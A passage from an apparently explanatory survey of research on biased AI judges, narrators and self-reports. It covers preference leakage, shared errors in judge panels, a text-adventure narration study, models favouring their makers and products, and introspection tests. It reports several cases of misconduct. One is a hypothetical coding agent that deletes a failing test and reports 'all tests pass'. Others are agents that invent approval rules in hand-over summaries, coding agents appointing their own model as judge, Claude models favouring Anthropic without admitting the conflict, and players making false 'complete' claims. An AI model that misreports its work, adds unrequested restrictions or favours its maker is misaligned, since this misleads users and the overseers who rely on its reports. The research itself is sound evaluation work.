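The bias survived a second round of training almost intact, so a contestant can benefit from it even if it was never trained on the judge's own text. Belonging to the same model family mattered much less. The 2.8% may be too low because the judges in that test were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro. A weak judge's verdicts are partly random, which pulls all win rates towards 50% and shrinks the gap between judges.

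The score rose with the share of training data that came from the judge, and the researchers found no safe threshold. The training method also made a large difference. The score was only 5.2% when students learned from the teachers' choices between pairs of answers instead of copying the teachers' answers.

### Why leakage is hard to detect

Anyone can check for direct self-preference, because it is clear which answers the judge wrote. Checking for preference leakage requires knowing what text a contestant was trained on, which most developers don't disclose.

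When Li and colleagues asked judges to identify their own students' answers, accuracy ranged from 30% to 53%, no better than guessing. The answers did contain clues to their origin, because a small classifier trained on examples could tell which of three students had written an answer 82.4% of the time. Preference leakage therefore probably depends on familiar features of the text rather than on self-recognition. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their distinctive style, the leakage score fell from 17.5% to 9.0% for GPT-4o and Gemini, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini.

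Simple remedies did little to reduce the bias. The researchers collected comparisons in which people had already picked the better answer and one answer came from a student of GPT-4, then measured how much more often the judge erred in one direction than in the other. This error bias was 17.8 with an ordinary prompt, 18.3 when the prompt warned against bias, and 15.6 when the judge reasoned step by step. A correction estimated from similar comparisons reduced it to 7.3, but making the correction requires labelled examples and knowing which contestants are students of the judge.

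Preference leakage could have affected judge models from the start. Li and colleagues list Vicuna among the models trained on the outputs of GPT models, and GPT-4 was the judge in Vicuna's first evaluation. They also compared AlpacaEval 2.0, where a version of GPT-4 is the judge, with a leaderboard based on human votes. Three Vicuna models ranked an average of 1.33 places higher on AlpacaEval 2.0. Preference leakage would produce a shift in this direction, but a shift of about one place for three models is very weak evidence of it.

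### Bias within families

In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026) looked for family bias in models that process images as well as text. Twelve models each wrote a caption for 4,500 images. Each model then scored all 54,000 captions twice, once with human-written captions for reference and once without, which gave 1,296,000 scores.

Some judges are stricter than others, and some models write better captions. To remove both effects, the researchers put the average scores in a grid with one column per judge and one row per caption writer. They standardised each column and then each row, so that every row had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A positive value means a judge rates a writer more favourably than the average judge does. All 12 models had positive values for their own captions, from 0.49 for Qwen2.5-VL-7B to 3.02 for InternVL2.5-8B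 when the judges saw reference captions.

The ratings also showed signs of bias within model families. Four of the models use a Qwen language model, and 9 of their 12 ratings of one another were positive. Only one other possible group of four had a higher count. LLaVA-1.5 favoured two of its successors (values of 1.40 and 1.30), both of which reuse parts or data from earlier LLaVA models. But GPT-4o and DeepSeek-VL2, which come from different companies, also strongly favoured each other. The researchers could not determine why, because the companies don't disclose enough about how they built the models.

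These values do not measure the bias in points. In a row of 12 numbers with a standard deviation of 1, no number can exceed √11, or about 3.3, however large the original differences were. InternVL2.5-8B's 3.02 shows that it stood far apart from the other judges in rating its own captions, but the difference could be a few extra points or many.

*Does a model's character affect how it judges other models?* (Garg, November 2026) provides the best evidence against a strong family bias. Language models trained to have different characters scored the same stories. A judge's character changed its scores, but judges only slightly favoured stories from their own character or family. Judges were also no better at recognising the character of the model that wrote a story when it came from their own family.

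Stories have no single right answer, and Li and colleagues found more leakage on subjective tasks than on mathematics, so if family bias were generally strong, it should have appeared in Garg's result. The result is also compatible with preference leakage, which was small when the judge and the data writer only belonged to the same family. A developer choosing between two judges should therefore probably worry more about who wrote the contestant's training data than about who made the judge.

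### Shared errors

A judge can also favour a contestant because both make the same mistakes. Suppose a judge and a contestant each answer 80 of 100 four-option multiple-choice questions correctly, and the judge passes the contestant's answer only if it matches the judge's own.

| | Independent errors | Identical errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both are right | 64 | 80 |
| Only the judge is right | 16 | 0 |
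| Only the contestant is right | 16 | 0 |
| Both are wrong | 4 | 20 |
| Score the judge gives the contestant | about 65 | 100 |

The contestant deserves 80 in both cases. With independent errors, the judge catches the contestant's 20 mistakes, except for the occasional one that matches its own wrong answer by chance, but it also rejects 16 correct answers, so the score is about 65. With identical errors, the judge catches none of the mistakes and gives a score of 100. The 35-point difference comes from the overlap in errors, not from style or authorship.

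To measure such overlap, one has to subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. A standard measure called *error consistency* does this in the same way as Cohen's κ:

k = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

Here c_obs is the share of questions on which both models are right or both are wrong, and a₁ and a₂ are their accuracies. In the example, c_exp is 0.64 + 0.04 = 0.68. Independent errors give k = 0, and identical errors give k = 1.

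Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, point out that k treats two different wrong answers as agreement. Their own measure, CAPA, counts them as disagreement. It also uses the probability that each model gives to every option instead of only its top choice. The formula has the same form as the one for k, but c_obs is now the probability that the two models would pick the same option, averaged over the questions. For questions with m options,

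c_exp = p̄₁p̄₂ + (1 − p̄₁)(1 − p̄₂) / (m − 1)

where p̄₁ and p̄₂ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. If the two models in the example fail on the same 20 questions but always choose different wrong options, k is still 1, while CAPA is only 0.42. CAPA is the better guide here, because this judge would catch all 20 mistakes.

Goel and colleagues used CAPA to compare nine judges with 39 other models on 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Each model answered every question twice, once as multiple choice and once in its own words. The researchers used the multiple-choice answers to measure accuracy and similarity. The judges marked the open-ended answers right or wrong without seeing a reference answer.

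Judges gave higher scores to models that were more similar to them, with an average correlation of 0.84. Accuracy explains part of this correlation, because accurate models deserve high scores and also tend to resemble capable judges. With accuracy controlled for, the correlation still ranged from 0.35 for Llama 3.3 70B to 0.65 for Llama 3.1 8B and two Gemma 2 models. For example, Qwen2.5-72B passed 71% of the answers by the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those by Llama 3.1 70B, even though Llama was more accurate on the multiple-choice version (51% to 41%).

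The researchers call this *affinity bias*, after the tendency of human recruiters to prefer candidates who resemble them. Despite the name, the example above shows that a judge can produce this pattern without preferring similar models. A judge that relies on its own knowledge will pass mistakes that it would also make. If this is the main cause, giving the judge a correct reference answer should help more than replacing it with a model from another company. The study shows only a correlation. To establish causation, researchers would have to make a model less similar to a judge without making it less capable, which nobody yet knows how to do well.

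Shared errors may also become more common as models improve. Goel and colleagues compared each of 130 models from a public leaderboard with models of similar accuracy from other developers. The more accurate models had more similar errors, and question difficulty explained little of the trend. All of these models predate the paper's publication in February 2025, so it is unclear whether the trend has continued.

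### When a panel of judges helps

A common remedy is to replace the single judge with a panel. Averaging their scores works well against a bias that only one member has. If one of five judges overrates a contestant by 10 points and the others are fair, the panel overrates it by 2, but if all five overrate it by 10, the panel does too.

A panel of judges can reduce self-preference. In their image-caption study, Koyama and colleagues combined five models, with weights fitted to human ratings. When the judges saw no reference captions, InternVL2.5-8B's measured bias towards its own captions was 3.03, and the panel's bias towards the same captions was 0.34. The panel agreed with people slightly better than GPT-4o alone did on one dataset and slightly worse on another. Pombal and colleagues' panel of five also reduced GPT-5's self-preference on code but did not remove it.

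A majority vote can also correct ordinary mistakes if the judges make different ones. When three judges are each right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right 89.6% of the time. If their errors are identical, the majority is still right only 80% of the time, so the two extra judges add cost without improving accuracy.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured where real panels fall between these extremes. Nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read pairs of sentences and decided whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The oracle label was the most common answer among 100 people. The study converts the correlation between the judges' errors into a number of effective votes:

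n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)φ)

In this formula, n is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors. For two equally accurate judges, the correlation between their errors equals the error consistency k. With nine judges and φ = 0.391, the result is 9 / 4.128 = 2.18, so the panel was worth about two independent judges. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth about 2.6 independent ones (1/0.391).

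The panel was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, compared with 71.8% for its best member, Qwen3-32B. Independent judges of the same quality would have reached about 94%. On three other datasets, the panel scored 2.5 to 6.5 points below its best member. Even when all nine judges agreed, as they did on 319 items, they were wrong on 29 of them (9.1%).

Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Errors had an average correlation of 0.389 between families, only slightly lower than the 0.437 between GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation, 0.603, was between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Keeping only the best judge from each family reduced the number of effective votes to 1.93. Step-by-step reasoning made the errors more correlated and lowered the panel's accuracy to 69.2%.

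The comparison with the best member is a little unfair to panels, because a developer without oracle labels doesn't know which judge is best. The nine judges were right 67.5% of the time on average, so the panel was 4.5 points more accurate than a randomly picked judge would be on average. A more serious objection is that people disagreed about many of the items. If a label is doubtful, all nine judges may differ from it for the same good reason, which would make their "errors" look correlated. But this can't explain the whole result, because the panel had only 2.67 effective votes even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, and 1.99 on RewardBench, a set of pairwise comparisons with fixed answers.

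Asking one model several times is even worse. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* reports correlations of 0.944 to 0.972 between repeated votes by Qwen3 judges and 0.664 to 0.706 for MiniMax's. By the formula above, nine votes with a correlation of 0.95 are equivalent to 1.05 independent votes.

More elaborate ways of combining votes have the same weakness. In *UDA* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a small neural network adjusts each judge's ratings towards the average of all the judges. It uses no human labels, but it takes into account how closely each answer resembles the judge's own. On 100 new prompts, the average correlation with human rankings rose from 0.65 to 0.81. The researchers acknowledge that the method may reinforce a bias shared by most judges, such as a preference for long answers.

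If judges share an error and its direction is known, a rule other than majority voting can help. The judges in AICET's study of feedback on faulty programs tended to approve almost everything, so majority voting helped only marginally. Treating an output as suspect whenever a few judges flagged it worked much better. This rule will presumably raise more false alarms, and it can't catch a mistake that every judge misses.

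Kohli recommends that anyone using a panel calculate its effective votes and treat the results with caution if there are fewer than half as many effective votes as judges. The calculation requires items with oracle labels, but the estimate settled at about 200 items. If the contestants answer the same items, the developer can also check whether any judge shares errors with a particular contestant. This tests whether a judge counts as "another model" more directly than checking which company made it.

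## When a model narrates another system

Suppose a narrator describes an agent that has 40 of its 48 units of budget left. The narrator can write "40 of 48 units remain", "most of the budget remains", or "a sixth of the budget is already gone". All three are accurate. It can also describe something other than the budget. If the reader is a model that must decide whether to continue, these choices can change its decision and therefore the test result, even though the narrator doesn't grade the test.

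### A game with a known truth

Bronder could measure a narrator's accuracy because the text adventure's engine records the true state of the game at every turn. The player, GLM-5.2, searches nine sites for a target and wins by naming the right site together with a hidden token. It has a budget of 18 to 96 units for its actions. It can also stop and declare the quest complete, unreachable or incomplete. A declaration of "complete" is always false, because a player that completes the quest wins at once.

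The narrator, Haiku 4.5, isn't told the solution, so its wording can't hint at it. Its prompt lists the characters and sites, but not the target's location, the token, which characters are reliable or whether the quest is solvable. A later audit couldn't reliably remove such hints, and Bronder compares the risk to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's unintended cues. Withholding the solution can't prevent errors about things the narrator has to describe, such as the remaining budget.

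The main experiment had five sets of 60 games. In four sets, the narrator described the budget as a lantern that dims as the player spends. It wrote in the voice of a heroic saga, an incident report or a work log, or in no special voice. In the fifth set, it had no special voice and gave the budget as a plain number.

To compare the narration with the engine's record, GLM-5.2 extracted every mention of the budget from 5,181 narrations. A script then applied rules that Bronder had fixed before seeing the count. It interpreted phrases such as "half" literally and counted a contradiction only if the stated value missed the true one by more than a twelfth of the starting budget or 1.5 units, whichever was larger. For example, if 40 of 48 units remain, "half" is off by 16 units, which exceeds the allowance of 4.

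The script found 407 contradictions, and 387 of them (95%) understated the budget.

| Voice | Budget shown as | Contradictions | Games ending in a claim of "complete" or "unreachable" | Median share of budget left when the player stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saga | Lantern | 149 | 19 of 60 | 29% |
| None | Lantern | 117 | 9 of 60 | 40% |
| Work log | Lantern | 92 | 19 of 60 | 44% |
| Incident report | Lantern | 47 | 17 of 60 | 31% |
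| None | Plain number | 2 | 23 of 60 | 17% |

There was about one contradiction for every ten narrations with the lantern, and one for every 585 with the plain number. The narrator had the correct value in both cases, so the lantern seems to have led to the errors.

Most of the errors occurred when at least three-quarters of the budget remained, and the narrator often said that a half, a third or a quarter was left. When the budget was nearly gone, the narrator gave accurate plain numbers. Bronder suggests that the narrator adds drama when the game has none. This may be right, but the 95% is weaker evidence for it than it seems, because there is little room to overstate a nearly full budget. Bronder also reports that 66% of the wrong values lay within 0.04 of a common fraction (1/4, 1/3, 1/2, 2/3 or 3/4). Those bands cover 40% of the range, so some of this clustering would occur by chance.

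### Whether the errors changed the player's verdicts

Players stopped earlier with the lantern. When the narrator had no special voice, the median player stopped with 19 units left, compared with 7 when the budget was a plain number. Bronder had predicted that the narrator's errors would explain this, because a player who wrongly believes the budget is almost gone might give up early.

The test of this prediction gave a null result. Bronder compared the last budget value each player read before stopping with the true value. The median difference was zero in all five sets, so players usually had the right figure when they stopped. Earlier false alarms could still have made them more cautious, which Bronder leaves to future work.

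How the narrator presented the budget may have affected the verdicts, even though the errors apparently did not. With no special voice, players claimed that the quest was complete or unreachable in 23 of 60 games with the plain number and in 9 of 60 with the lantern. Across all five sets, 85 of the 87 such claims were false. The most accurate narration went with the most false claims. Bronder noticed this pattern only afterwards and treats it as a hypothesis to test. The 60 games in each set also came from only 12 quests, so they are not 60 independent results. If the pattern is real, an evaluator who has confirmed that a narrator is accurate still doesn't know how the narrator affects the model under test.

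A second copy of Haiku 4.5, the interpreter, turned the player's prose into game commands. When one player wrote "But I do not halt yet", the interpreter recorded a decision to stop, with the verdict "complete" and a confidence of 0.75. Of the 256 recorded decisions to stop, 11 did not clearly come from the player. Without those 11, the saga voice drops from joint first to last of the three voices in its rate of "complete" and "unreachable" claims.

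### Bronder's four checks

Bronder proposes four checks to run before treating a model's verdicts as evidence about the model:

1. Check that the model can give a weaker verdict. On four quests, each run ten times, adding the option "incomplete" reduced claims of "complete" or "unreachable" from 38 of 40 games to 7.
2. Tell the model what counts as success and see whether false verdicts disappear. One sentence of explanation reduced them from 18 in 59 games to none in 58.
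3. Count how many runs reached a verdict at all. With the explanation, only 10 of the 58 games did, compared with 43 of 59 without it, so part of the improvement came from players giving fewer verdicts.
4. Repeat each setup at least ten times. On three of four quests, no single outcome occurred in as many as eight of ten runs.

These checks take little effort, and any evaluator could use them. None of them compares the narration with the true state of the game, though that comparison produced one of the study's clearest results. An evaluation that uses a narrator needs that comparison as a fifth check.

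All these results come from one player and one narrator in one invented world. Bronder does not expect the effect sizes to carry over to other systems and plans to repeat the experiment with a different narrator.

### How models describe their own makers

The budget errors benefited nobody, but a model that describes its own maker has a conflict of interest. Finke and Casper (2026) tested for this in *Corporate Loyalty*, a preregistered audit (they published their hypotheses and methods before collecting the data). They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies. They used 25 prompts, such as requests for a summary and questions about whether the author was fair or whether to boycott the company.

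Judge models scored each response from 1 to 5 on its language, its content and its completeness, with higher scores for responses more favourable to the company. The completeness score went up if the response left out damaging information. The average of the three, Y, follows the model

Y = μ + α + β + γ + ν + θχ + ε

where μ is the overall average, and α, β, γ and ν adjust for the responding model, the story, the judge and the prompt. The term χ is ½ if the story is about the responding model's maker and −½ if it isn't, and ε is random error. θ is therefore the extra favour that a company's models show their maker. The researchers scaled it so that 1 is the largest possible bias in the maker's favour. The last column of the table converts θ back to the five-point scale, where the largest possible difference is 4 points.

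| Maker | θ | 95% interval | Points on the 1–5 scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI | 0.148 | 0.135 to 0.161 | 0.59 |
| DeepSeek | 0.082 | 0.065 to 0.099 | 0.33 |
| Anthropic | 0.047 | 0.031 to 0.064 | 0.19 |
| OpenAI | 0.036 | 0.023 to 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Alibaba | 0.004 | −0.015 to 0.022 | 0.02 |
| Meta | −0.003 | −0.017 to 0.012 | −0.01 |
| Google | −0.011 | −0.025 to 0.002 | −0.04 |

Models from the first four companies favoured their makers by a statistically significant margin. No one would notice a difference of 0.14 to 0.19 points in a single conversation, but the bias repeats across millions of them. At each of the four companies, the newest model had the lowest θ or tied for it, though the gap at OpenAI was only 0.001 (0.031 for GPT-5.5 and 0.032 for GPT-4o).

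The judge models could be biased. Finke and Casper checked whether judges gave more favourable scores to responses about their own makers and found no such effect. They did not test whether judges prefer responses written by models in their own family. Such a bias should raise a model's scores on all stories about equally, so it should largely cancel out of θ.

A more basic limitation is that the audit measures favour, not accuracy. There is no record of how badly a given story should reflect on a company. A model that advises against a boycott gets a more favourable score whether or not the advice is sound. The audit can show that Grok is softer on xAI than other models are, after adjusting for how soft Grok is in general, but it can't show which model describes the story correctly.

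Some of the bias may also come from models doubting the evidence. In a keyword search, Anthropic's models appeared to question whether a story was real in 22% of responses about Anthropic and 9% of responses about other companies. Adjusting for the date each model's training data ends hardly changed the results, so ignorance of recent news is probably not the explanation. Finke and Casper can't tell whether companies trained this behaviour deliberately, caused it by accident, or did neither.

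*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used questions where the company's name shouldn't affect the answer. In one, a user considering an investment in an AI company asks how likely the AI bubble is to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. They often mentioned a conflict of interest, but rarely admitted that it had affected the estimate. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a slight bias against Google. The researchers developed most of their tests on Claude, so the tests may be better at finding Claude's biases than other models'. Still, both studies found that Claude models favour Anthropic and that Google's models don't favour Google.

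### Recommending and choosing one's own products

Models also tend to recommend themselves. *How Language Models Learn Taste* (Parikh, 2026) asked 102 models to recommend an AI assistant. Anthropic's models named Claude in 92% of their answers, compared with 15% for other companies' models. This preference doesn't seem to extend to all of a company's products, because Google's models recommended Google's search engine and browser less often than other models did. *Self-Promotion in LLM Recommendations* (Dubash and Friedler, 2026) compared models' rankings of AI products with benchmark results. OpenAI's, Anthropic's and Google's models ranked their own company's products only 0.2 positions too high.

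Coding agents can act on such a preference without recommending anything. *The Quiet Bundling* (2026) reports three experiments with two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code (running Claude Opus 4.6) and OpenAI's Codex (running GPT-5.3). When the agents graded 25 pieces of code with randomly assigned author labels, neither meaningfully favoured code with its own label. But when they wrote programs that had to call a language model, Claude Code chose Anthropic's software more than 80% of the time, and Codex chose OpenAI's almost every time.

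In the third experiment, the agents designed evaluation systems for tasks such as certifying elections and arbitrating contracts. With no list of models to choose from, both agents almost always appointed their own model as the judge. This matters more for evaluation than the choice of software does, because a developer who asks an agent to set up a test may unknowingly get a judge from the agent's own family, with the biases described in earlier sections.

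When a prompt recommended a competitor, Codex often switched, while Claude still appointed itself 92% of the time. The same Claude model did so only 7% of the time when the researchers used it through the programming interface, without Claude Code. For the choice of software, the figure fell from 88% to 16%. Claude Code adds instructions and a list of skills, one of which concerns Anthropic's own interface, and in one case Claude's reasoning cited that skill. The comparison doesn't separate the skill's effect from that of everything else Claude Code adds. Claude also had some reason to refuse to switch software, since the researchers had invented the benchmark figures in the competitor's favour and Claude noted that they looked designed to push it. But most of the preference depends on the product around the model. The identity given to GPT-4o also determined which company it favoured in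 the word-matching test by Lehr and colleagues. It preferred OpenAI to Google in 98% of matches as ChatGPT and in 10% as Gemini.

The grading result may not hold for other material. Betley and colleagues gave coding agents a file of answers that all came from one model but were labelled with different models' names. Claude Code gave higher scores to answers labelled Claude Opus 3 than to those labelled GPT-4o, and Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. The answers were text rather than code, and labels may have more influence when quality is harder to check.

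### What a test of fidelity needs

An evaluator testing a narrator's fidelity needs a factual record that no model wrote. Bronder's game engine provides one. For agents that do real work, a log of their actions can serve the same purpose. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) adds a list of what the agent has permission to do. The agents in that study wrote summaries for a successor to continue from, and 1.2% to 2.4% of the summaries contained a restriction that wasn't on the list. In one case, the summary turned a single rejection into a standing rule that the agent needed approval. The researchers checked only summaries that an automatic rule had flagged, so the true rate may be higher.

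The evaluator also has to break the narration into claims that can be checked against the record. *Can LLM Agents Stick to the Script?* (2026), a benchmark for models that narrate interactive stories, keeps a numbered list of simple facts, for example that the player doesn't yet know who the villain is. A claim like "the agent made good progress" can't go on such a list until someone defines what would make it false.

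Checking claims finds errors but not omissions. Suppose a coding agent runs its tests, sees one fail, deletes that test and runs the rest. "All tests pass" is then true and badly misleading. The evaluator therefore needs two rates:

error rate = contradicted claims / checkable claims

omission rate = facts left out / facts that the narration should include

In the example, the error rate is 0. If the narration should have included the failure, the deletion and the final result, the omission rate is 2/3.

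The second denominator is difficult to choose. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) counted every action in the logs of 5,115 agent sessions and found that the agents' reports mentioned only 9.4% of them. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims, so a high omission rate was inevitable, and most of the missing actions may not have mattered. It would be more useful to list in advance the facts that a reader needs, such as failures, deleted files and actions that the user hadn't approved, and count only those. *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces* (2026) takes a related approach. A program turns the log into a structured report, a model narrates it, and the evaluation rates both faithfulness and exhaustiveness.

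The evaluator should also record the direction of each error and whom it favours. Bronder found errors in about 8% of narrations, and nearly all of them made the budget look smaller, which the error rate alone would not show. When a narrator describes its maker's system, the evaluator can have it narrate the same log again under a competitor's name and compare the errors and omissions in both versions.

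## When a model reports on itself

Evaluators can check a narrator's description of an agent's actions against a log. But a model that narrates itself might also have information that no log contains, such as how it reached an answer or what it would have done with a different prompt. If so, evaluators could learn more from its self-reports than from a second model's reports about it.

*Privileged access* is information a model has about itself that an outside observer with the same visible evidence lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses hunger as a human example. People know they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while everyone else has to infer it.

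A correct self-report doesn't prove privileged access, because an observer might have got it right too. Even a model that recognises its own writing may rely on clues that any reader could use. Another example is temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words. *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?* (Comșa and Shanahan, 2025) describes a model that correctly infers its own temperature, and counts this as a minimal example of introspection. But a high temperature makes text more erratic, which any reader can notice. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (Song, Lederman and colleagues, 2025) found that models predicted their own temperature no better than they predicted other models'. It proposes a stricter definition, under which a model introspects only if its way of learning about its internal states is more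 reliable than any method a third party could use with the same or less computation.

A test for privileged access therefore needs an *observer baseline*, which is how well a second model does at the same reporting task when it sees only the visible text.

### Predicting one's own behaviour

*Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) gave the observer more help by training it on the other model's behaviour. A typical question asks a model whether its answer would be even or odd if it had to continue the sequence "1, 4, 6". The researchers got the oracle label by giving the model the sequence in a separate conversation. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour. They then tested both on kinds of task that neither had seen in this training, without letting them reason step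 by step.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come only from one model being more capable. More training data wouldn't have closed the gap. In a separate test, GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 training examples, at 35.2%.

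The researchers also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet; this training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its behaviour had changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. This suggests it wasn't just repeating facts about itself memorised in the earlier training.

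Binder and colleagues suggest that a model internally works out what it would answer, then identifies the property it was asked about. That would explain why self-prediction failed for long outputs. Models did no better than guessing the most common answer when they predicted the length of a response or the sentiment of a film review they would write. They also had no advantage over another model in predicting whether a challenge such as "Are you sure?" would change their answers. Llama was right about itself 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o was right about Llama 76.5% of the time. Even where self-prediction worked, about half the predictions were wrong, and before training the models did little or no better than guessing the most common answer.

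*Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) raises a further objection. If two models have different training data, each may predict itself better than the other can simply because they differ. According to the overview in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), the similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-report in tests of linguistic judgement. A fair test should therefore include an observer that closely resembles the model.

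### Explaining one's own computations

*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* includes such observers. Its researchers trained explainer models on three tasks, with labels from interventions and other interpretability methods:

- In activation patching, the researchers replace some of a model's activations for "Paris is the capital of" with those for "Rome is the capital of". The explainer predicts whether the output changes, and to what.
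- In input ablation, they remove a hint such as "Hint: B" from a multiple-choice question, and the explainer makes the same kind of prediction.
- In feature description, the explainer says what kind of text activates a given direction in the model's activations.

The table shows how often explainers got the whole prediction right when the target was Qwen3-8B.

| Explainer | Activation patching | Input ablation |
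|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained to explain | 64.0% | 83.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained to explain | 54.1% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 8.9% |

The models described features of Llama-3.1-8B, and a judge model scored their descriptions against reference descriptions on a scale of 0 to 100. Llama-3.1-8B scored 76.2 on itself, ahead of Qwen3-8B at 70.3 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B at 74.1 at best. But two close relatives did just as well: the earlier Llama-3-8B scored 77.0, and the chat version of Llama-3.1-8B scored 77.1. The advantage on this task seems to come from having activations similar to the target's, which makes the target's activations easier to interpret, rather than from being the same model. A self-report still has an advantage over an unrelated model's report, but a closely related model may be able to provide the same information.

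*Training Language Models for Introspective Oversight* (2026) reports a larger advantage. An observer that shared its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) with the assistant it monitored, Qwen3.6-27B, reached an average AUROC of 0.907. Two larger models from other families reached 0.684 and 0.647 after training on the same data. However, when the observer could reason before answering, it only roughly matched GLM-5.3, an outside model that read the transcript, so reading the transcript well can apparently make up for a lack of privileged access.

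The evidence behind a report can also matter more than who writes it. In *The Quine Test* (2026), models' free descriptions of themselves scored 0.904 for fidelity to their choices, while descriptions that an outside model wrote from 90 observed choices scored 0.771. When the models had to describe themselves from the same 90 choices with the same prompt, they scored 0.781, which was within sampling error of the outside model's score. The models evidently drew on something besides those choices in their free descriptions, but this comparison can't show whether it was privileged access.

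### Injected concepts

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models could report a change to their activations while their input stayed the same. The method is called *concept injection*:

1. Record the model's activations for the prompt "Tell me about dust", and subtract its average activations for the same prompt with other words. The difference represents the concept of dust.
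2. Tell the model that an experimenter may inject "thoughts" into its activations.
3. Add the dust pattern to the activations, and ask whether the model detects an injected thought and what it is about.
4. Repeat the question without an injection.

A trial counted as a success only if the model said that it detected a thought, named the concept correctly, gave a coherent answer, and reported the detection before it mentioned the concept. The last condition is important because someone reading only the text could not tell that a concept had been injected until the model mentioned it.

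Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer (one of the successive stages of a model's computation). The ordinary versions of the Claude models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, but among the other models success didn't closely follow general ability. Models without chat training succeeded no more often than they gave false alarms.

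Failures were much more common than successes. In one, an injection of "ocean" affected Opus 4.1's wording, but the model did not report detecting it. It wrote, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." Stronger injections often made the answers incoherent. When Lindsey asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", affirmative answers rose from 20% to 42% with an injection, but just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the concept.

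To test whether an injection makes a model more likely to say yes to anything, Lindsey asked unrelated questions to which the model normally answers no. The injections did not produce more "yes" answers. This is good evidence that at least some of the reports depended on the injected state, but weaker evidence that anything else in them is accurate, such as a claim that a thought felt "intense". Claude Sonnet 4, a language model from the same family as the model being tested, decided which reports counted as successes.

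### Sham runs, matched disturbances and observers

Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, built a test with a fuller set of controls, published in August 2026. A model receives an ordinary benchmark question, Ferrara alters one part of its computation, and the model then has to say whether anything changed. Three controls rule out explanations other than introspection:

1. In a *sham run*, the model gets the same questions, but nothing changes inside it. This shows how often it reports a change by default.
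2. In a run with a *matched disturbance*, Ferrara pushes the activations in a random direction, at a strength that disrupts the output as much as the targeted change does. If the model answers the same way in both cases, it may have noticed that something was wrong, but not what.
3. For the observer baseline, an unaltered model sees only the visible text of the altered run and answers a matching question about it. If it does equally well, the report contains nothing that an outside reader couldn't have inferred.

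Two changes of the same size can disrupt a model to very different degrees, so matching their effects is harder than matching their sizes. Ferrara measured how far each change shifted the model's next-word probabilities. For Qwen2.5-7B, the shift was 0.234 for the targeted change and 0.231 for the random one.

The score compares two rates. The *hit rate* H is how often the model reports a change when there was one, and the *false-alarm rate* F is how often it reports a change in sham runs. Then

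d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(F)

where Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. For yes-or-no answers, AUROC is ½ + (H − F)/2. The table applies both formulas to five imaginary models.

| How the model answers | H | F | d′ | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "something changed" | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0.50 |
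| Always "nothing changed" | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Usually "something changed", whatever happened | 95% | 95% | 0 | 0.50 |
| Rarely reports a change, but is usually right when it does | 20% | 1% | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| Often right in both kinds of run | 84% | 16% | 2.0 | 0.84 |

The model that always answers "something changed" detects every change, but it gives the same answer on sham runs, so its answers carry no information. (Φ⁻¹ is infinite at 100%, so researchers usually adjust such rates to slightly below 100%. The adjustment is the same for H and F, so d′ is still 0.) The fourth model misses four out of five changes, but its rare reports of a change are informative. Its rates resemble those of Opus 4.1 in Lindsey's experiment.

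### Detection at chance in eight open models

Ferrara applied the test to eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters, in more than 78,000 measurements. None distinguished altered runs from sham runs better than chance. In the largest part of the experiment, with 11,216 pairs of runs, AUROC was about 0.5007. By the formula above, the models would report a change only about 14 more times in 10,000 altered runs than in 10,000 sham runs. Some models gave nearly constant answers. In a smaller test of all eight, Qwen2.5-7B reported no change in every run it answered, altered or sham. Mistral 7B reported a change in about 95% of altered runs and 90% of sham runs.

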